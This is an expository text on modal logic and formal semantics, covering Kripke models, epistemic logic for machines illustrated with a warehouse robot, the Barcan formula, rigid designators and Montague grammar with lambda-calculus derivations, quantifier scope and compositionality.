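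The language gains two symbols, □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly", and a new clause for each. The clauses for ¬, ∧ and → work as they did for Tarski, except that they now define truth at a world.

1. □A is true at w if and only if A is true at every world accessible from w.
2. ◇A is true at w if and only if A is true at one or more worlds accessible from w.

In *Semantical Analysis of Modal Logic I* (1963), Kripke gave essentially this definition, but he also singled out one member of W as the real world and assumed that every world is accessible from itself. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* starts with no restriction on R, so the same clauses can give the meanings of many different words. If the accessible worlds are those in which everyone obeys the firm's rules, □ means "the rules require that". If they are the worlds that the robot cannot distinguish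 from w, □ means "the robot knows that". If W contains moments instead of worlds and R is "earlier than", □ means "it will always be the case that".

□ means "at every accessible world" and ◇ means "at some accessible world", so they behave like ∀ and ∃. For example, ◇A is equivalent to ¬□¬A, just as "some box is sealed" is equivalent to "not every box is unsealed".

### The four warehouse worlds

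In all the worlds we need, box a is light and sealed, and box b is heavy and sealed. Box c may be heavy or light, and sealed or unsealed, which gives four worlds. It is heavy in w1 and w2 and light in w3 and w4, and w1 is the actual world. The robot weighs box c but cannot see whether it is sealed, so it cannot tell w1 from w2, or w3 from w4.

| World | Box c | "Every heavy box is sealed" | Accessible worlds | Does the robot know it? |
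|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | heavy, unsealed | false | w1, w2 | no |
| w2 | heavy, sealed | true | w1, w2 | no |
| w3 | light, unsealed | true | w3, w4 | yes |
| w4 | light, sealed | true | w3, w4 | yes |

The proposition that every heavy box is sealed is the set {w2, w3, w4}. The robot knows a proposition at a world if every world accessible from that world belongs to the proposition. The robot knows this one at w3 and w4, because the worlds accessible from each are {w3, w4}, a subset of {w2, w3, w4}. Box c cannot be a counterexample if it is light, so the robot does not need to see its seal. The proposition is also true at w2, but the robot does not know it there, because w1 is accessible from w2 and the proposition is false at w1.

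The proposition that the robot knows that every heavy box is sealed is therefore {w3, w4}. If we apply the clause for □ again, we find that the robot knows that it knows this in the same worlds, {w3, w4}. In w1 and w2, it knows that it does not know this.

"It might be that every heavy box is sealed" is true in w1 because w2 is accessible from w1 and every heavy box is sealed in w2. A robot that displays this sentence today is therefore right, even though some heavy box is unsealed. The robot also knows in every world that box c is either sealed or unsealed, but not which. So □(A ∨ B) does not entail □A ∨ □B.

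### What state-descriptions lacked

Carnap's state-descriptions already provided a set of alternatives. The robot's notation has three names and two one-place predicates, which makes six atomic sentences and therefore 2⁶ = 64 state-descriptions. Carnap called a sentence necessary if it held in all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modern Origins of Modal Logic* (2010) explains an odd consequence of this definition. Every atomic sentence is true in some of the state-descriptions, so "Possibly box a is unsealed" is a truth of logic. But replacing "box a is unsealed" with "box a is both sealed and unsealed" makes the sentence false, and a truth of logic should stay true under such a replacement.

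In 1959 Kripke solved the problem by letting a model contain any set of possible worlds, not just the set of all of them. The warehouse model includes only four of the 64 arrangements, and "Possibly box a is unsealed" is false at all four. A formula is valid only if it is true in every Kripke model, including models with few worlds, so a sentence can be necessary in one model without being a logical truth.

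In 1959 Kripke still identified a world with an assignment of truth values, so two different worlds could not give every atomic sentence the same truth value. His 1963 paper dropped this restriction. Suppose the same boxes are heavy and the same boxes are sealed in two worlds, but the robot has weighed box c in only one of them. The notation has no atomic sentence about weighing, so every atomic sentence has the same truth value in both worlds. But different worlds are accessible from each, so the robot knows different things in them.

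Kanger, Montague, Hintikka and Arthur Prior also thought of a relation between worlds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Prior credited the idea to Peter Geach. The encyclopedia credits Kripke with treating worlds as mere points at which to evaluate sentences. Kripke wrote that Hintikka had found a similar semantics and that Kanger's was similar but more complex. He was most surprised by a paper by Bjarni Jónsson and Tarski, which he discovered when his own was almost finished. In 1951 they had studied algebras with added operators and shown how to represent them using sets. In modal terms, such an operator takes the set of worlds where A is true and returns the set where ◇A is true. They did not mention modal logic, and Tarski did not notice the connection.

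### What the axioms require of the relation

Logicians had axioms for necessity long before they had this semantics. By 1932 C. I. Lewis (not the David Lewis who criticized Markerese) had described five systems, and people disagreed about principles such as "Whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary". Such principles are hard to judge from the words alone. With frames, whether one holds depends on the accessibility relation.

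| Axiom | Formula | Condition on R | For a robot's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | □A → A | reflexive: wRw for every w | what it knows is true |
| 4 | □A → □□A | transitive: if wRv and vRu, then wRu | if it knows A, it knows that it knows A |
| B | A → □◇A | symmetric: if wRv, then vRw | if A is true, it knows that it cannot rule A out |

An axiom is valid on a frame if all its instances are true at every world under every valuation. Each axiom in the table is valid on exactly the frames that meet its condition. The proof for T has two halves.

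Suppose R is reflexive and □A is true at w. Then A is true at every world accessible from w. One of these is w itself, so A is true at w, and □A → A is true there.

Now suppose R is not reflexive, so some world w is not accessible from itself. Choose a valuation that makes an atomic sentence p true at exactly the worlds accessible from w. Then □p is true at w but p is false there, so □p → p is false at w and T is not valid on the frame.

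The second half depends on our freedom to choose the valuation. *Reasoning About Knowledge*, a textbook by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, gives an example with two worlds, s and t, where p is true at both and only t is accessible from either. With this valuation, no instance of T fails even though s is not accessible from itself, because the same sentences are true at s and t. If we change the valuation to make p false at s, T fails.

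For B, suppose v is accessible from w but w is not accessible from v. Make p true only at w. Then ◇p is false at v, so □◇p is false at w although p is true there.

Not every use of □ should satisfy T. Suppose a safety rule requires that every heavy box be sealed, and that the worlds accessible from any world are those where the rule is followed (w2, w3 and w4). "It must be that every heavy box is sealed" is then true even in w1, where the rule is broken. The relation is not reflexive, since w1 is not accessible from itself. T should fail here because people do not always do what they ought to. Most logicians who study obligation replace T with a weaker axiom, □A → ◇A, under which whatever is required is also permitted. This axiom corresponds to the condition that every world has at least one world accessible from it.

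### What Kripke's completeness results established

A formula is provable in an axiom system if it follows from the axioms by the system's rules. A system is sound for a class of frames if everything provable in it is valid on all of them, and complete if everything valid on all of them is provable. Kripke proved soundness and completeness for four systems, each with its own class of frames. The class for the system T, which he called M, is the reflexive frames. Adding axiom 4 to T gives S4, whose frames are reflexive and transitive, and adding axiom B to T gives a system whose frames are reflexive and symmetric. Adding both axioms to T gives S5, whose frames are reflexive, transitive and symmetric.

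Kripke tested a formula by trying to build a counterexample. To test □p → □□p on reflexive frames, for example, we start with a world w at which the formula is false.

1. □p is true at w and □□p is false at w.
2. Since □□p is false at w, there must be a world v accessible from w at which □p is false.
3. Since □p is false at v, there must be a world u accessible from v at which p is false.
4. Since □p is true at w, p is true at every world accessible from w, which includes v and w itself.

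If R has to be transitive, u is also accessible from w, so p must be both true and false at u. The attempt to build a counterexample fails, and Kripke showed how to turn such a failure into a proof from the axioms of S4. If R does not have to be transitive, there is no contradiction, and the three worlds are a counterexample.

Suppose, for example, that a robot's scale detects only differences of more than a kilogram. Let box c weigh 19 kilograms in w, 20 in v and 21 in u, and let one world be accessible from another if the weights differ by at most one kilogram. Let p be "Box c weighs at most 20 kilograms". In w the robot can rule out 21 kilograms, so □p is true. In v it cannot, so □p is false there. Since v is accessible from w, □□p is false in w. In this model, the robot in w knows that the box weighs at most 20 kilograms but does not know that it knows.

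Kripke also showed that a program can decide whether a formula is provable in these four systems. In S4 the attempt to build a counterexample may go on forever, but a formula has a finite number of subformulas, say n, so there are at most 2²ⁿ ways to sort them at a world, and a program can recognize when the construction starts repeating. In 1962, however, Kripke proved that a modal logic with quantifiers is undecidable even if its only predicates are two one-place ones, such as the robot's "heavy" and "sealed". A program can still easily check a sentence against a particular set of four worlds and three boxes, but no program can decide for every sentence whether it is valid in every Kripke model.

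The completeness results do not determine which system is right for "must" or "knows". Someone can accept Kripke's theorem about S4 and still use T because they doubt that knowing something implies knowing that one knows it. In the 1970s logicians also found modal systems that are not complete for any class of frames, so the results do not extend to every modal logic.

### Knowledge as a property of a system

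The four-world calculation follows a definition that computer scientists use to design systems with many parts. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) describe a system of components and an environment. A global state consists of the environment's state and each component's local state. A component knows a fact in a global state if the fact holds in every global state of the system in which that component has the same local state.

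The warehouse robot's local state is the result of weighing box c, and the environment is the condition of the boxes. The result is "heavy" in w1 and w2 and "light" in w3 and w4, so the definition gives the answers in the table. Having the same local state is a reflexive, symmetric and transitive relation, so this kind of knowledge obeys the axioms of S5. The axioms also hold with the scale that detects only differences of more than a kilogram. If its display may be off by a kilogram, the designer includes the displayed number in the local state, and the robot knows whatever holds in all the states with that number.

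The definition is useful because a machine's behaviour depends on its local state. If the robot's program displays "Every heavy box is sealed" in w2, it also displays that sentence in w1, where the sentence is false. A designer who wants the robot's reports to be always true can let it display the sentence only in w3 and w4, where the robot knows that every heavy box is sealed.

What a machine knows also depends on the rest of the system. Van der Meyden, in lecture slides on the textbook, defines a run as a function that gives the global state at each moment, and a system as a set of runs. The worlds are the points in these runs. If the firm installs a machine that seals every heavy box before it reaches the robot, and this machine never fails, then w1 never occurs. The robot now knows in w2 that every heavy box is sealed, although nothing inside the robot has changed.

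Fagin and colleagues call this notion of knowledge external because a designer uses it to reason about the system, and the machine cannot use it to answer questions. A robot whose only memory is one bit for "heavy" or "light" knows in w3 that every heavy box is sealed, even if it has no symbol for "sealed". The account therefore cannot show that a machine's own symbols have the meanings we assign to them. A machine also counts as knowing every logical consequence of what it knows, however hard the consequence is to compute. Philosophers call this problem logical omniscience.

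The axioms of S5 do not always fully describe the knowledge in a system. Fagin and colleagues give the example of two robots, Alice and Bob, and a fact p about their surroundings. Alice does not know whether p is true, but she is sure that if p is true, Bob knows it, and that if p is false, Bob does not know that it is false. This is consistent with S5, but it cannot happen if the robots first observe their surroundings and then talk, never forget anything, and send only honest messages. If p were false, Bob could tell Alice that he did not know p, and she could conclude that p was false. Yet neither robot had any information that p was false, and they cannot discover a fact about their surroundings only by talking to each other. So p must be true. Alice can reason in the same way, so she knows p, which contradicts the description.

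The situation becomes possible if p is "The line between Alice and Bob is working". Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it, so he knows p, but Alice cannot tell whether the message arrived. If the line were down, Bob would not know it was down, because Alice might have sent nothing. The earlier argument fails because Bob could not use a broken line to tell Alice that he does not know p. A designer therefore has to check which combinations of states the system can produce, rather than assume that every Kripke model for S5 describes one.

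Communicating by message also limits what a group of machines can know. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In a Kripke model with one accessibility relation for each machine, a fact is common knowledge at a world if it holds at every world reachable from there in any number of steps along any of the relations. Halpern and Moses (1984), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, proved that practical systems cannot attain common knowledge in this strict sense, and studied weaker versions that they can.

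### Worlds with different boxes

So far every world has contained the same three boxes. In another 1963 paper, "Semantical Considerations on Modal Logic", Kripke gave each world its own domain, the set of things that exist there. The clause for ∀ then becomes:

∀xA is true at w if and only if A is true at w of everything in the domain of w.

Suppose w2 is the actual world, and the robot has now inspected all three boxes and found them sealed. It can rule out w1, w3 and w4. But it has not looked behind the shelves, so it cannot rule out another world, w5, which is like w2 except that it also contains an unsealed fourth box, d.

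Boxes a, b and c, the only things in the domain of w2, are sealed in both w2 and w5. So at w2 the robot knows of each box that it is sealed, and ∀x□sealed(x) is true. But box d is not sealed in w5, so "Every box is sealed" is false there. The robot therefore does not know at w2 that every box is sealed, and □∀x sealed(x) is false at w2.

This is a counterexample to the Barcan formula, ∀x□A → □∀xA, which Ruth Barcan proposed as an axiom in 1946. The formula is valid if all worlds have the same domain, as *Semantics for Modal Predicate* proves. If everything in the domain of w satisfies A at every accessible world, and those worlds contain nothing else, then ∀xA is true at all of them. Notes from a course at MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) call the formula intuitively objectionable in many contexts, and an inventory that may be missing a box is one of them.

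The converse, □∀xA → ∀x□A, fails when an accessible world lacks something that exists in the current one. Let A be "x exists". In every world, everything in that world exists, so □∀xA is true at w5. But box d exists in w5 and not in w2, which is accessible from w5, so ∀x□A is false at w5.

A modeller also has to decide whether "Box d is sealed" has a truth value in w2, where there is no box d. Kripke gave such sentences a value. Divers (2016), in *Philosophical Issues from Kripke's 'Semantical Considerations on Modal Logic'*, quotes his comment that the different treatments are "alternative conventions" and all tenable.

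Another option is to keep a single domain containing every box that might exist and add a predicate "present". "Every box is sealed" then becomes ∀x(present(x) → sealed(x)). The Barcan formula is valid again, but it does no harm, because the robot can know of each present box that it is sealed without knowing that every present box is sealed. This is probably the easier option for software, which can keep one list of possible boxes and mark the ones in the building. It is also more expressive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Max Cresswell observed that quantifiers over one fixed domain, together with such a predicate, can define the quantifiers that vary from world to world, but not the other way round. Some philosophers object to quantifying over things that do not exist and prefer a separate domain for each world.

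### Names that keep their bearers

In these calculations, "c" stands for the same box in every world. In his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke called such an expression a rigid designator and argued that ordinary names are rigid. Most descriptions are not rigid; "the unsealed box", for example, stands for box c in w1 and w3 and for nothing in w2 and w4.

Kripke was arguing against the view, which philosophers associate with Frege and Bertrand Russell, that a name has the meaning of a description. If "box c" meant "the unsealed box", then "Box c might be sealed" would mean "The unsealed box might be sealed". The first sentence is true in w1, because box c is sealed in w2, but the second seems to be false, because there is no world where the unsealed box is sealed.

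A defender of descriptions can answer that we should first find the unsealed box in w1 and then ask whether that same box is sealed in w2. This gives the right result for sentences with "might". Kripke replied that the problem also affects simple sentences. "Box c is sealed" is true at w2, and a description that stands for nothing at w2 cannot explain why. The defender could choose a description that stands for box c in every world, such as "the box that is actually unsealed", but that concedes that the name is rigid.

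In *Vacuous Names and Fictional Entities*, Kripke uses the example of Moses to separate two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether Moses would have existed in some other situation only if the things people say about him had been true there. The other is whether we can know in advance that, in the actual world, Moses existed if and only if those things are true. Kripke answered no to both. Moses might have done none of the things in the story, and people can use a name successfully even if much of what they believe about its bearer is wrong.

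Rigid names cause a problem for models of knowledge. Suppose a second camera records box c under the label "k7". If both names are rigid, "c = k7" is true in every world, so the robot counts as knowing it even if nobody has matched the two records. To avoid this, a modeller can let a label stand for different boxes in different worlds, using what Carnap called an individual concept, a function from worlds to objects. This is reasonable if, as far as the robot can tell, the label might be on another box, but the modeller must give up Kripke's treatment of names for this purpose. How a name gets its bearer is a separate question, which Kripke answered with a chain of uses leading back to the object.

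### Choosing the worlds and deciding what they are

If a model includes too few worlds, a machine can count as knowing too much. A loudspeaker that plays the same recording whatever happens has only one local state, so it knows a statement exactly when the statement is true in every world of the model. Box a is sealed in all four warehouse worlds, so the loudspeaker knows that box a is sealed. The mistake is that the model has no world in which box a is open. Anyone who claims that a machine knows something in this sense has to say which worlds they considered, and an opponent can reasonably ask them to include more.

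The accessibility relation depends on what the modeller wants to describe. *Reasoning About Knowledge* holds that there is no one true notion of knowledge and recommends choosing axioms to suit the application. For belief, it drops T and requires only that an agent does not believe a contradiction. Suppose the robot's scale is broken and displays "light" in w1. If the accessible worlds are those in which a working scale would display "light", they are w3 and w4, and the robot believes that every heavy box is sealed, which is false in w1. The robot does not know this, because if the scale can fail, the global states in which it displays "light" include some with a heavy, unsealed box.

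The mathematics doesn't specify what the worlds are. W is just a set and R a relation, and Divers points out that calling the theory "angelic semantics" would be no less justified than naming it after possible worlds. He insists on separating the pure semantics from its applications. The pure theory is enough for the completeness proofs, but to give truth conditions for "Box c might be sealed", we also have to connect the members of W with ways the warehouse could be.

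David Lewis, in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), held that other possible worlds are universes as real as ours and unconnected to it in space or time. He could then explain possibility without assuming it, by taking "possibly" to mean "in some universe". But this requires an enormous number of universes. Lewis also thought that each thing exists in only one universe, so for him "Box c might be sealed" is true because a box that closely resembles box c is sealed in another universe. Kripke objected that when we say what might have happened to someone, we are talking about that person, not someone similar.

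Robert Stalnaker accepted possible worlds but rejected Lewis's view that they are universes. For him, a possible world is a way things might have been, something like a property the whole universe could have had. Such a property can exist even if nothing has it, just as a seating plan can exist without anyone sitting down. This view doesn't require other universes to exist, but it takes the notion of "might have been" for granted.

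Kripke thought that we specify possible worlds rather than discover them. When we describe a situation in which box c is sealed, we don't have to work out which box in it is c, because our description is already about c. In the preface to the 1980 edition of *Naming and Necessity*, he compared possible worlds to the 36 ways in which two dice can land. Each outcome is a miniature world that includes only the facts about the dice. The four warehouse worlds are also miniature worlds. They include only the facts about which boxes are heavy and which are sealed, so a sentence about the boxes' labels has no truth value in any of them until the modeller adds labels. Adding labels may turn each world into several.

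## Deriving the meaning of a sentence from its words

So far a person has had to translate the robot's English into logic. Someone who already understood "Every heavy box is sealed" chose the formula ∀x(heavy(x) → sealed(x)), and Tarski's clauses gave that formula truth conditions. But the clauses don't connect the formula to the English words, so a translator who chose ∃x(heavy(x) ∧ sealed(x)) instead would have broken no rule. Montague's method provides the missing rules, which calculate the formula from the words and the grammar.

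### A fragment of English

Montague worked on fragments, small parts of English for which he listed every word and every rule. Montague (1973), in *The Proper Treatment of Quantification in Ordinary English*, made his fragment as simple as he could while covering all the puzzling cases of quantification and reference that he knew. Its only determiners are "a", "the" and "every". According to *On PTQ*, a guide to the paper, he had planned to include many more, but he gave up on plurals and so dropped most of the other determiners. Partee, in *Montague's "Linguistic" Work*, describes a handwritten introduction to a 1968 talk in which he called the analysis of ordinary language "both rather easy and not very important". His student Hans Kamp told her that Montague was nonetheless genuinely interested in it.

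A fragment for the warehouse needs a list of words and three syntactic rules:

1. An adjective and a noun form a noun ("heavy" and "box" form "heavy box").
2. A determiner and a noun form a noun phrase ("every heavy box").
3. A noun phrase and a verb phrase form a sentence ("Every heavy box is sealed").

Rule 1 produces a noun, so it can apply to its own output, as in "heavy labelled box". These few rules therefore generate infinitely many sentences.

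Each syntactic rule has a matching semantic rule that gives the meaning of the resulting expression from the meanings of its parts. The linguist Emmon Bach named this the rule-to-rule hypothesis. Together, the meanings of the words and the three semantic rules determine the truth conditions of every sentence in the fragment.

### Compositionality as a homomorphism

An algebra is a set together with some operations on its members. The expressions of a fragment form an algebra whose operations are the syntactic rules, and their meanings form another algebra with operations of its own. Montague required the assignment of meanings, h, to be a homomorphism between the two. This means that for every syntactic operation F there is a semantic operation G such that, for all expressions α and β that F can combine,

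h(F(α, β)) = G(h(α), h(β)).

Suppose John and Mary walk, and John and Bill sing. Let F join two verb phrases with "and", and let G be intersection. On the left side of the equation, we build "walks and sings" and then look up its meaning. On the right side, we look up the meanings of "walks" and "sings" and then intersect them, which gives {John, Mary} ∩ {John, Bill} = {John}. Both sides must give the same answer, and the same G must work for every other pair of verb phrases.

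Some assignments of meanings fail this test. Suppose h gives each sentence its truth value in w1, and F inserts "might". "Box c is sealed" and "Box a is heavy" are both false in w1, so any G must give the same value to "Box c might be sealed" and "Box a might be heavy". But the first is true, because the robot cannot rule out w2, and the second is false, because box a is light in every world. Truth values are therefore too coarse to serve as the meanings of sentences in a fragment with "might".

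Propositions pass the test. The meaning of "Box c is sealed" is {w2, w4}, and the meaning of "Box a is heavy" is the empty set. The clause for ◇ maps the first set to {w1, w2, w3, w4}, which is the meaning of "Box c might be sealed", and maps the empty set to itself, which is the meaning of "Box a might be heavy".

If a rule needs only the extensions of the parts, we can apply it one world at a time. *On PTQ* points out that this also determines the intension of the whole, which collects the results for all the worlds. The derivations below all work this way, but verbs such as "seeks" need more than extensions.

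### Types and lambda terms

Rule 2 treats "every" as a part, so "every" must have a meaning of its own. Tarski's clause for ∀ defines when a formula beginning with ∀x holds, but assigns no object to ∀ itself. Montague found suitable objects in the theory of types, which the logician Alonzo Church had put into its modern form in 1940.

A type is a label for the kind of thing an expression stands for. The basic types are e for individuals and t for truth values. If σ and τ are types, then (σ,τ) is the type of functions from things of type σ to things of type τ. "Sealed" has the type (e,t), because it stands for a function that takes an individual and returns true if that individual is sealed. This function carries the same information as the set of sealed things, so we can use either one.

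A noun phrase such as "every heavy box" combines with a verb phrase of type (e,t) to form a sentence of type t, so the noun phrase has type ((e,t),t). A determiner takes a noun and returns a noun phrase, so it has type ((e,t),((e,t),t)). The number of possible meanings grows quickly with each type. If the three boxes are the only individuals, there are 2³ = 8 functions of type (e,t), 2⁸ = 256 of type ((e,t),t), and 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ possible meanings for a determiner, which is about 18 billion billion.

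Lambda terms are names for these functions. Muskens (2011), in *Type-Logical Semantics*, explains that there are just two ways to build them up. Application puts a function next to an argument of the right type. Abstraction puts λx in front of an expression and so forms a function of x. A rule called lambda conversion simplifies the result when an abstraction meets its argument:

λx[sealed(x)](c) = sealed(c).

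To convert, we delete λx and put c in place of every x that λx governed. A variable that is free in the argument must stay free. For example, λy∃x[next(x, y)] stands for the property of having something next to it. If we apply this term to x and just replace y with x, we get ∃x[next(x, x)], which means that something is next to itself. If we first rename the variable governed by ∃x to z, we get the correct result, ∃z[next(z, x)].

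### "Every heavy box is sealed"

Until now the variables have ranged only over boxes. Later examples need two robots, r1 and r2, so we add them to the individuals in every world and add a predicate "box". Suppose each robot weighs more than 20 kilograms and nobody has taped either shut. In the table below, P and Q are variables of type (e,t).

| Expression | Type | Lambda term |
|---|---|---|
| every | ((e,t),((e,t),t)) | λPλQ∀x[P(x) → Q(x)] |
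| heavy | ((e,t),(e,t)) | λPλy[heavy(y) ∧ P(y)] |
| box | (e,t) | λz[box(z)] |
| is sealed | (e,t) | λz[sealed(z)] |

All three semantic rules are function application. We apply the adjective to the noun, the determiner to the noun, and the noun phrase to the verb phrase.

**Rule 1, "heavy box".** The term for "heavy" takes the term for "box" as its argument:

λPλy[heavy(y) ∧ P(y)](λz[box(z)])
= λy[heavy(y) ∧ λz[box(z)](y)]
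= λy[heavy(y) ∧ box(y)].

**Rule 2, "every heavy box".** The term for "every" takes this result as its argument:

λPλQ∀x[P(x) → Q(x)](λy[heavy(y) ∧ box(y)])
= λQ∀x[λy[heavy(y) ∧ box(y)](x) → Q(x)]
= λQ∀x[(heavy(x) ∧ box(x)) → Q(x)].

**Rule 3, the sentence.** The noun phrase takes the verb phrase as its argument:

λQ∀x[(heavy(x) ∧ box(x)) → Q(x)](λz[sealed(z)])
= ∀x[(heavy(x) ∧ box(x)) → sealed(x)].

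The two robots satisfy the part after ∀x because they are not boxes. In w1, box c is still a counterexample, so the sentence is false there. The sentence is true in w2, w3 and w4, which have no counterexample, so the derivation yields the proposition {w2, w3, w4}, as the translation by hand did.

Under the term for "heavy", a heavy box is something that is heavy and is a box. This is right if "heavy" means "over 20 kilograms", but the same analysis fails for "fake", because a fake seal is not a seal. "Fake" can have the same type as "heavy", but it needs a different function.

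Lewis's objection to Markerese does not apply to these formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Montague used logical notation only for convenience. Any equivalent formula would work, and one could skip the notation and calculate directly with the functions.

In this derivation, the phrase "every heavy box" has a meaning after the second rule. No part of the final formula corresponds to the phrase, but only because lambda conversion simplifies the last step. This answers Bertrand Russell and many later philosophers, who held that grammar disguises the logical form of a sentence and could point to the phrase's absence from the formula. Muskens concludes that the grammatical and logical views of a sentence are compatible, and finds it ironic that a version of Russell's own theory of types was needed to show it.

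Montague's grammar has a rule that turns "box" directly into "every box", and other rules for "a" and "the", so it does not list "every" as a word. *On PTQ* suggests that he may have regarded logical words as part of the grammar. Treating "every" as a word with its own lambda term, as most semanticists now do, gives the same truth conditions and makes determiners easier to compare.

### What names and quantified phrases have in common

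"Box c" and "every heavy box" can appear in the same positions, and "or" can join them. The simplest theory would also give them the same kind of meaning. Some theorists had suggested that "every pig" stands for a universal, generic pig. Lewis ridiculed such proposals by asking what colour this pig would be.

Montague instead gave names the same type of meaning as quantified phrases. "Box c" becomes λP[P(c)], which returns true for exactly the properties that box c has. Rule 3 then applies unchanged, and λP[P(c)](λz[sealed(z)]) simplifies to sealed(c). Partee traces this treatment to Montague's earlier work on verbs such as "seeks", for which he needed a meaning for "a unicorn" that did not depend on unicorns existing.

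If we consider only w1 and leave the robots aside, we can replace each property with the set of boxes that have it, so "is sealed" becomes {a, b}. There are eight such sets, and each noun phrase picks out some of them. A sentence is true if the set for its verb phrase is one of those that its noun phrase picks out.

| Noun phrase | Sets it picks out | Number | Is {a, b} among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
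| box c | those that contain c | 4 | no |
| every heavy box | those that contain both b and c | 2 | no |
| some heavy box | those that contain b or c or both | 6 | yes |
| no heavy box | those that contain neither b nor c | 2 | no |

"And" and "or" now work for any pair of noun phrases. "Box a and some heavy box" picks out the sets that both its parts pick out, which are {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}. The set of sealed boxes in w1 is {a, b}, so "Box a and some heavy box are sealed" is true in w1.

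In 1981 Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper developed this idea into the theory of generalized quantifiers. The theory treats a determiner as a relation between two sets, A for the noun and B for the verb phrase. "Every" requires A to be a subset of B, "some" requires them to overlap, and "no" requires them not to. "Most" requires that more members of A are in B than outside it. First-order logic cannot express this last relation, but it is as easy to state and check as the others. In w1 "Most boxes are sealed" is true, because two of the three boxes are sealed, and "Most heavy boxes are sealed" is false, because only one of the two heavy boxes is.

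The theory also explained where the word "ever" can occur, which grammarians had not managed to describe. "No box ever leaked" is fine, but "Some box ever leaked" is not. "Ever" often occurs with negation but doesn't require it, as "Every box that ever leaked is here" shows. William Ladusaw proposed in 1980 that "ever" needs a downward-entailing expression, one that allows us to infer from a set to its subsets. For example, "no" is downward-entailing because "No man walks" entails "No father walks".

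| Determiner | "ever" in the noun | "ever" in the verb phrase |
|---|---|---|
| no | downward: "No box that ever leaked is here" | downward: "No box ever leaked" |
| every | downward: "Every box that ever leaked is here" | not downward: "Every box ever leaked" is bad |
| some | not downward: "Some box that ever leaked is here" is bad | not downward: "Some box ever leaked" is bad |

The entries for "every" follow from its definition. If A is a subset of B, then so is every subset of A, which is why "Every box is sealed" entails "Every heavy box is sealed". But a subset of B may not contain all of A, so "Every box is sealed" does not entail "Every box is sealed and labelled". Whether a sentence sounds right can thus depend on a mathematical property of meanings. Ladusaw's proposal needed refining, because words of this kind differ in how strong a negative context they require. "Ever" is also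 fine in the question "Has box c ever leaked?", which is neither true nor false and so has no entailments in the ordinary sense.

### Two readings of one sentence

Suppose the log says, "Every robot scanned a box." Robot r1 scanned only box a, and r2 scanned only box b. Whether the entry is true depends on how we read it:

∀x[robot(x) → ∃y[box(y) ∧ scanned(x, y)]]

∃y[box(y) ∧ ∀x[robot(x) → scanned(x, y)]]

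The first formula is true, since it requires only that each robot scanned some box, but the second requires a single box that every robot scanned and is false. None of the words is ambiguous, and there seems to be only one way to divide the sentence into phrases. A homomorphism can give each expression only one meaning, so Montague defined his on derivations, which record the rules that produced a sentence and the order in which they were applied. This sentence has two derivations, so it can have both meanings.

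One derivation starts by combining "scanned" with "a box". Montague let the verb take the meaning of a whole noun phrase as its argument. If T is a variable of type ((e,t),t), "scanned" becomes

λTλx[T(λy[scanned(x, y)])].

Applying this to "a box", λQ∃y[box(y) ∧ Q(y)], gives λx∃y[box(y) ∧ scanned(x, y)], the property of having scanned a box. Both r1 and r2 have this property, so "Every robot scanned a box" is true.

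The other derivation uses a rule called quantifying-in. It begins with "Every robot scanned it₁", where "it₁" is a placeholder that corresponds to a variable. Abstracting over the variable gives λy∀x[robot(x) → scanned(x, y)], the property of having been scanned by every robot. The rule then puts "a box" in place of "it₁" and applies the meaning of "a box" to this property. No box in the warehouse has the property, so the sentence is false on this reading.

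The second formula entails the first, so the English sentence may have only the weaker meaning, and people may sometimes use it when the stronger claim also happens to hold. But "Every robot scanned exactly one box" needs two readings, because neither entails the other. If r1 scanned only a and r2 only b, each robot scanned exactly one box, but there is no box that both scanned. If r1 scanned a and b and r2 scanned a and c, there is exactly one box that both scanned, but each robot scanned two.

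Many linguists disliked quantifying-in. English has no word "it₁", and as *The development of Montague grammar* observes, the rule has no syntactic justification and exists only to get the meanings right. These linguists developed two main alternatives.

Robin Cooper's method builds the sentence only once. When it reaches "a box", it can store the phrase's meaning and leave a variable in its place. After it computes the meaning of "Every robot scanned y", it retrieves the stored meaning and applies it to the result, which gives the second reading. The method needs no placeholder words, but the meaning of a phrase now includes the contents of a store. The method must also restrict the order of retrieval, because in "A robot in every aisle scanned box c", retrieving "every aisle" before "a robot in y" would leave a variable that no quantifier binds.

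Type shifting changes the verb instead. A general rule gives "scanned" an additional meaning that takes the object T and then the subject U, and lets the object have wide scope:

λTλU[T(λy[U(λx[scanned(x, y)])])].

If T is "a box" and U is "every robot", this simplifies to the second formula. No placeholder or store is necessary, but every transitive verb has several meanings of different types, and the verb phrase sometimes has to take the subject as its argument.

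The three methods produce the same two formulas for the log entry, so we cannot determine from its truth conditions which method is right. They differ in whether the extra complexity lies in the syntax, in a store or in the meanings of words. For someone who has to say what a machine's sentence means, choosing a method matters less than listing all the readings and saying which one is intended. A sentence with three quantified phrases can have up to six scope orders, which is a practical problem for parsers.

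### Is compositionality an empty requirement?

The homomorphism equation requires only that some function G exist, and a function can be any pairing that gives each input a single output. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* illustrates this with an absurd account of French, in which "Le chien aboie" means that the dog barks, "Le chat aboie" means that the cat dances, and "Le chat pue" means that the skunk eats. Sentences that share a word need not have related meanings. There is still a function from the meanings of the parts to the meaning of the whole, because no combination of inputs has two outputs. The account would fail to be compositional only if exchanging two expressions with the same meaning changed the meaning of a sentence.

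Zadrozny (1994), in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved that even this restriction is easy to avoid. Take any language and any assignment m of meanings to its expressions. There is another assignment μ such that, for all expressions s and t,

μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s),

where s.t is the result of combining s with t. The first equation makes μ compositional, and the second allows us to recover the original meanings. The trick is to let μ(s) be a table. One row pairs s itself with its original meaning m(s), and for each expression t another row pairs μ(t) with μ(s.t). The tables can refer to one another in circles, so Zadrozny used a version of set theory that allows this and is consistent if the standard version is.

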